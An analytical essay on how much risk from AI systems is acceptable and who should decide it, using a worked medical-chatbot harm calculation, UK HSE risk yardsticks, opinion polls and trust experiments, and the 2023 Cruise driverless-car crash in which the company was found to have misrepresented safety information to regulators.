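The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, requires developers who sign it to decide how much risk they will accept. For each major risk, they normally define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must explain how using these levels keeps the risk acceptable, add a safety margin for errors in their tests, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk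 acceptable.

However, the developers choose the levels themselves, and may describe the probability of harm in words such as "moderate". A company could therefore comply by promising to add safeguards once its model can help a novice plan a cyberattack, without saying what chance of a successful attack it would tolerate. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* takes roughly this approach, basing its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to a catastrophe.

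*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) would prefer companies to state a limit on the harm itself, such as less than a given chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. There is little sign that any frontier developer does so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies, and all got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June, urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers and says that leading companies' policies "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". These findings don't rule out that a company has set a numerical limit somewhere in its documents.

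Some numerical limits exist, but they apply to test results rather than harm. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Nobody can convert these limits into a number of injuries without knowing how people use the model.

A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes down a limit. Developers have a fair reason to avoid setting a numerical limit on harm, since nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to check whether a company has met it. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a written limit would at least let outsiders dispute it and notice if the company later raised it.

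### A hundred harms a day

Suppose 500 million people each ask a medical chatbot two questions a day. One answer in ten million causes serious harm, which sounds very safe. But a billion answers a day means

1,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 100 harms a day

or 36,500 a year. Suppose that ten of the 100 people harmed each day die and the rest recover. That makes 3,650 deaths a year, and gives each user a risk of

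3,650 / 500,000,000 ≈ 1 in 137,000 a year

The company could check every answer with a second model, which would halve the harm and cost 2p an answer, or £20 million a day. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide HSE has since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. At that value, preventing five deaths a day is worth £8.25 million, so the check would cost about 2.4 times its benefit, not counting the illnesses it prevents.

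Suppose also that a careful nurse on a telephone line would cause serious harm with one in five million answers, and that the chatbot saves 30 lives a day by persuading people with heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance.

| Yardstick | Is the chatbot acceptable without the second check? |
|---|---|
| No harm at all | No, and it would not be acceptable with the check either |
| As low as possible | No, because the company could halve the harm |
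| As low as reasonably practicable | It depends on whether 2.4 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate |
| HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public | Yes, by a wide margin |
| No worse than a competent human | Yes, because it causes harm half as often as the nurse |
| Benefits that outweigh harms | Yes, because it saves three people for each one it kills |

In its guide, HSE mentioned a suggestion that companies should pay up to ten times the benefit where the risk is highest, but admitted that nobody had worked out how this factor should fall as the risk decreases. An inspector would demand the check for this chatbot if they thought a factor of three was right, but not if they thought two was enough.

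HSE's limit is the least suitable here because it was meant for risks such as those of living near a factory. It caps the risk to each person but not the number of people exposed. Even a risk of one in a million a year would mean 500 deaths a year among 500 million users. The limit for disasters would not cover these deaths, because they would occur separately, with no single accident killing 50 people.

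### When the harm falls on one group

Now suppose that all ten daily deaths occur among five million users who take a particular heart medicine, because the chatbot overlooks a dangerous interaction with a common painkiller. The total is the same, but the annual risk for these users is

3,650 / 5,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1,370

which is more than seven times HSE's limit for the public. The average had hidden this, so a numerical limit protects people only if somebody checks it separately for each group that might be at higher risk.

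The answer also changes under other standards. The chatbot may now be much worse than a nurse for these patients, even though it is better on average. It would still pass a strict comparison of total benefits and harms, which is a good reason not to rely on that comparison alone. Under the UK's draft principles for self-driving cars, the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

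HSE has dealt with a similar problem in gas safety. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But some of the deaths occurred because landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks, putting their often young tenants at greater risk, so HSE took enforcement action despite the low average. HSE's guide also let inspectors demand more costly safeguards near hospitals or large numbers of children or elderly people.

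### When withdrawal would also cost lives

If a chatbot causes ten deaths a day but saves 30 lives, a regulator that withdrew it entirely would cause 20 more deaths a day. Going without a technology can therefore be more dangerous than using it. HSE makes the same point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by heating homes and powering life-support machines.

But withdrawal is rarely the only alternative. If the company stopped the chatbot from advising the five million people on the heart medicine, it would prevent all ten deaths. If the benefits are spread evenly among users, only 1% of the total benefit would be lost, or about one life every three days. A company that defends its product by comparing it only with having no product may be overlooking a better version that it could easily sell.

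Claims of benefit should also meet the same standard of evidence as claims of harm. A company that demands proof that its chatbot caused a death, but counts every user who called an ambulance as a life saved, will tend to find that the benefits are greater. Even a real net benefit doesn't settle what the company owes the families of the people who died.

### Who should decide

Developers know their systems best and can change them within hours. They also profit from lenient risk limits and do not bear most of the harm. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the whole industry without any company appearing unusually careless. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models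 became too dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, writes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that deciding which risks are worth the benefits "requires inclusive public discourse".

Standards bodies can decide how every company should measure a chatbot's error rate, but engineers have no special authority on how many errors people should accept. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observe that standards committees consist mostly of people from the industry, have little experience of human rights, and are hard for charities and consumer groups to join without funding.

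Regulators are better placed to make the judgement because they can compare risks across industries and do not profit from sales. HSE developed its figures over decades of dealing with employers, workers and the public. But regulators depend on companies for much of their information, and voters cannot remove them. They may also be too cautious, because people blame a regulator more readily for deaths caused by a product it approved than for deaths that a delayed product would have prevented.

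Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide which risks people must accept for each other's benefit. The European Commission has called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility". But legislatures tend to agree on wording and leave others to decide what it means. EU legislators required risk to be "acceptable" without defining the term, and the UK Parliament left ministers to work out what a careful and competent driver does.

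The people affected know which harms matter most to them, and their lives are at stake. For the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), members of the public learned about self-driving cars and discussed the trade-offs before giving an opinion. They moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the standard of the average driver. However, a small group of volunteers may not represent everyone, and a majority can vote to accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. The people a new system would save also rarely know that it would save them, so they seldom argue for it.

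The UK's process for self-driving cars combines several of these. Parliament set the general standard, officials wrote the principles and asked the public about them, and ministers will decide which cars to allow. According to BIBA (2026), which represents British insurance brokers, the final principles will go to Parliament for approval next year. This division of work seems sensible, and other countries could copy it for medical chatbots or hiring software. Copying it for frontier models would be much harder, because a catastrophe could kill people in countries whose governments had no say in the release.

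## Whether public confidence follows the evidence

A company can meet the strictest limit on risk and still fail to convince the public that its system is safe. If ministers approved a driverless car that crashed less often than a careful human driver, many people might still refuse to ride in it, while others dozed at the wheel of a much less capable car. The European guidelines of 2019 call for individuals and society to be confident that AI systems will not cause unintended harm. That confidence depends on what people believe as well as on how the systems behave.

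### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that more trust is a poor goal, since the victims of a fraudster have already trusted too much. She thinks a better goal is for people to trust only the trustworthy, which they can do only if they have evidence they can judge. An advertisement for a clinic, for example, can increase a patient's trust in a doctor without making the doctor any more trustworthy.

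Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply this distinction to AI. They call a system trustworthy if it can do what the user relies on it to do, and add that the user's trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes that trust. Suppose doctors trust a scan-reading program because its screen looks expensive. They would trust it just as much if an engineer secretly made its readings worse, so their trust is unwarranted even if the program is good. To test whether trust is warranted, a researcher can measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again.

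| | The system is safe enough | The system is not safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | Patients benefit from a program that catches tumours their doctors miss | Over-reliance: a driver reads a newspaper because the car has never yet needed help |
| People distrust it | Disuse: a patient ignores a correct warning about mixing two medicines | Doctors check every answer or switch the program off |

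A campaign to build trust moves people from the bottom row to the top, which helps if the system is safe enough and causes harm if it isn't. A poll showing that trust has risen is therefore not good news on its own. People's trust can also match the system's safety by luck. The doctors who trusted the program because they liked the screen will trust its next version too, whether or not it is good.

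### The AI Act and acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the European Commission confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The proposal was meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness" through conformity assessment. For many systems, the maker itself would judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

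They object that an engineer's judgement does not give a citizen good reason to accept a product's risk, particularly if the engineer's employer profits from selling it. They also think nobody can establish a product's trustworthiness once and for all before it goes on sale, because trustworthiness depends on continuing checks and on someone answering for failures. If the law calls an approved system "trustworthy", people may stop asking whether it deserves their trust.

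Approval under the Act may not reassure people. Those who trust an institution tend to find the risks it manages more acceptable, though researchers are unsure which attitude causes the other. If trust comes first, approval will reassure only citizens who already trust the Act. Laux and colleagues found little evidence on whether citizens would trust it. Their search returned 541 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, but only nine were empirical studies of the kind they needed, and none of those had participants from the EU.

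Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that no law can make people trust anything. A law can punish makers whose products do not deserve trust, and leave the public to notice. *Beyond trustworthy AI* observes that the final Act sets no explicit goal for human trust, which on this view is a strength. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* (Ho and Caals, 2024) describes the Act as a division of labour: regulators oversee the certification of high-risk systems, and everyone else can use the CE mark as a shortcut. The Act also requires makers to monitor high-risk systems after the sale, so approval is less final than Laux and colleagues suggest.

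But the shortcut is only as reliable as the checks behind the mark. The maker of a hiring model will attach the mark after doing its own assessment of the model. If a notified body had been involved, the only visible difference would be an identification number beside the mark. A rejected applicant is unlikely to see the mark or the number, because the employer bought the software.

### How confident people are

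*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% believed regulation was needed, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*.

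Newer polls cover fewer countries but distinguish more clearly between AI systems, companies and governments. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about AI's decisions, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers the businesses that use it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the research centre AP-NORC that asked about trust in political parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers regulation. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) describes the EU's Eurobarometer survey, which also covers regulation.

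| Confidence in | Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | YouGov, 1,099 US citizens, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | "How much do you trust" AI to make ethical decisions? Unbiased ones? | 23% and 32% said "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
| Companies | Gallup, US adults, 2026 | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |
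| Political parties | AP-NORC, in Labow, 2,140 US adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | Which party do you trust to do a better job of handling AI? | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |
| Regulation so far | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 US adults, 16 June to 19 July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
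| Regulation in principle | Eurobarometer, in The Brussels Times, EU citizens, February to March 2026 | Should AI be "carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints? | 80% agreed |

AP-NORC's main finding was that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. That question is about pace, and someone who trusts today's chatbots with a recipe could still worry about next year's models.

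People can also have confidence in AI systems without having confidence in regulators. In Annenberg's poll, 29% of people who had used AI heavily in the past month expected it to have a positive impact on the United States over ten years, compared with 9% of people who had not used it. Yet 63% of the heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users who thought so.

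Europeans seem less alarmed about AI than Americans. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports from a nine-country survey that 35% of continental Europeans say AI already harms society, compared with 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral answers about AI's merits or said they did not know. These answers would not count as distrust under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, which requires a belief that the system may let you down.

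In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself. The newest European result, published on 2 December in Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026), concerns only personal data, and a company that people consider careless with data may still build safe cars. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reported that 51% of Europeans now consider their digital rights well protected, up from 44% in the previous survey.

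None of these polls can show whether confidence follows the evidence, because the pollsters asked about AI in general, not about a system whose safety anyone had measured. Experiments can come closer to showing this.

### Labels, explanations and accuracy figures

Most experiments on labels change what people are told about a system but not the system itself. In 2023 Scharowski and colleagues surveyed about 300 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. But they did not test whether people could tell a system that deserved the label from one that didn't, so a label might raise trust in a bad system just as much.

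In a Japanese experiment that Laux and colleagues describe, more people trusted a nursing care plan prepared with AI when they learned that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human has almost no influence. For example, an employer could truthfully say that a human is involved in hiring even if a recruiter reads only the top-ranked applications.

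Openness can also reduce trust. O'Neill observed that after the UK required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, the public seemed only to become more suspicious of scientists and drug companies. That is a failure if the goal is more trust, but the reports still succeeded if they gave people good reasons to be suspicious.

Explanations have a similar problem. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer questions, such as whether a review was positive, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. To see why that matters, suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability q. A user accepts its right answers with probability r and its wrong answers with probability w, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The probability that she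 ends up right is

q · r + (1 − q) · (1 − w)

Suppose a program is right 80% of the time, and its user accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If she reaches the right answer whenever she rejects a wrong one, she is right 82% of the time. Now suppose an explanation leads her to accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. She accepts 92% of the program's answers overall instead of 82%, so a researcher would record a large increase in trust. But she is now right only 80% of the time, the same as the program on its own.

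Accuracy figures look more promising. In 2019 Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. People trusted the model more when they were told its accuracy was higher, but the stated figure mattered less once they had seen how often the model was right. Warranted trust should depend on observed accuracy in this way, but that requires people to find out whether the model's answers were right, which is often impossible in hiring.

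Some designs reduce over-reliance on AI. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI system when they had to make their own decision first or wait for the advice. Participants liked these designs least, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to avoid them.

### Relying on a system without trusting it

Professional training only partly protects people from relying too much on AI. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. This was a small experiment with no patients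 at risk, and radiologists might be more careful at work, though they might also be more tired.

Ordinary users report the same habit. In the KPMG and Melbourne study, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI. Since only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, some people probably rely on systems they say they distrust. An employee might do so because her manager expects it, or because checking a summary takes as long as writing one. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of confidence. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their trust in it remained low.

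People also sometimes trust algorithms less than the evidence warrants. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. But in other experiments, Kennedy and colleagues, whose work Laux and colleagues review, found that people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than an expert's when predicting world events or whether an offender would commit another crime. Trust seems to depend more on the task than on any general liking or dislike for machines.

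### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise had evidence in its favour. Earlier that year it had reported 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles, and a human driver had caused the first impact in this case. Its staff emphasised the human driver's role to officials and journalists but did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the rest from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that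 the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end of the video, and that nobody from Cruise had told them what happened in that part. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators more than any plan to deceive. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation of the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month.

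Outsiders know a company's crash rate largely from the company's own reports. If it leaves out the worst part of one crash, they have reason to doubt its account of the others. This helps justify the permit suspension, even though one injury hardly changes a crash rate measured over a million miles. Waymo's much longer safety record would also be much less convincing if the company hid a crash.

### Driverless cars since 2023

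The public seems to have reacted less to the Cruise crash than the regulator did. The American motoring organisation AAA asks US drivers each year about riding in a fully self-driving car. The share who said they would be afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in January 2023, months before the crash. It was 66% in early 2024 and 61% in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 13% said they would trust the car.

Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI drives about as well as people, not better. The evidence on Waymo supports much more confidence than that, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But Waymo operates in only a few cities, and "AI driving a car" could also mean a driver-assistance system with a much weaker record. People who distrust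 self-driving cars in general may be right about most of the ones they could buy.

Public opinion on self-driving cars has moved in the same direction as the evidence, but Gallup's figures cannot establish that the evidence caused the change. Growing enthusiasm for AI probably doesn't explain it, because the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026.
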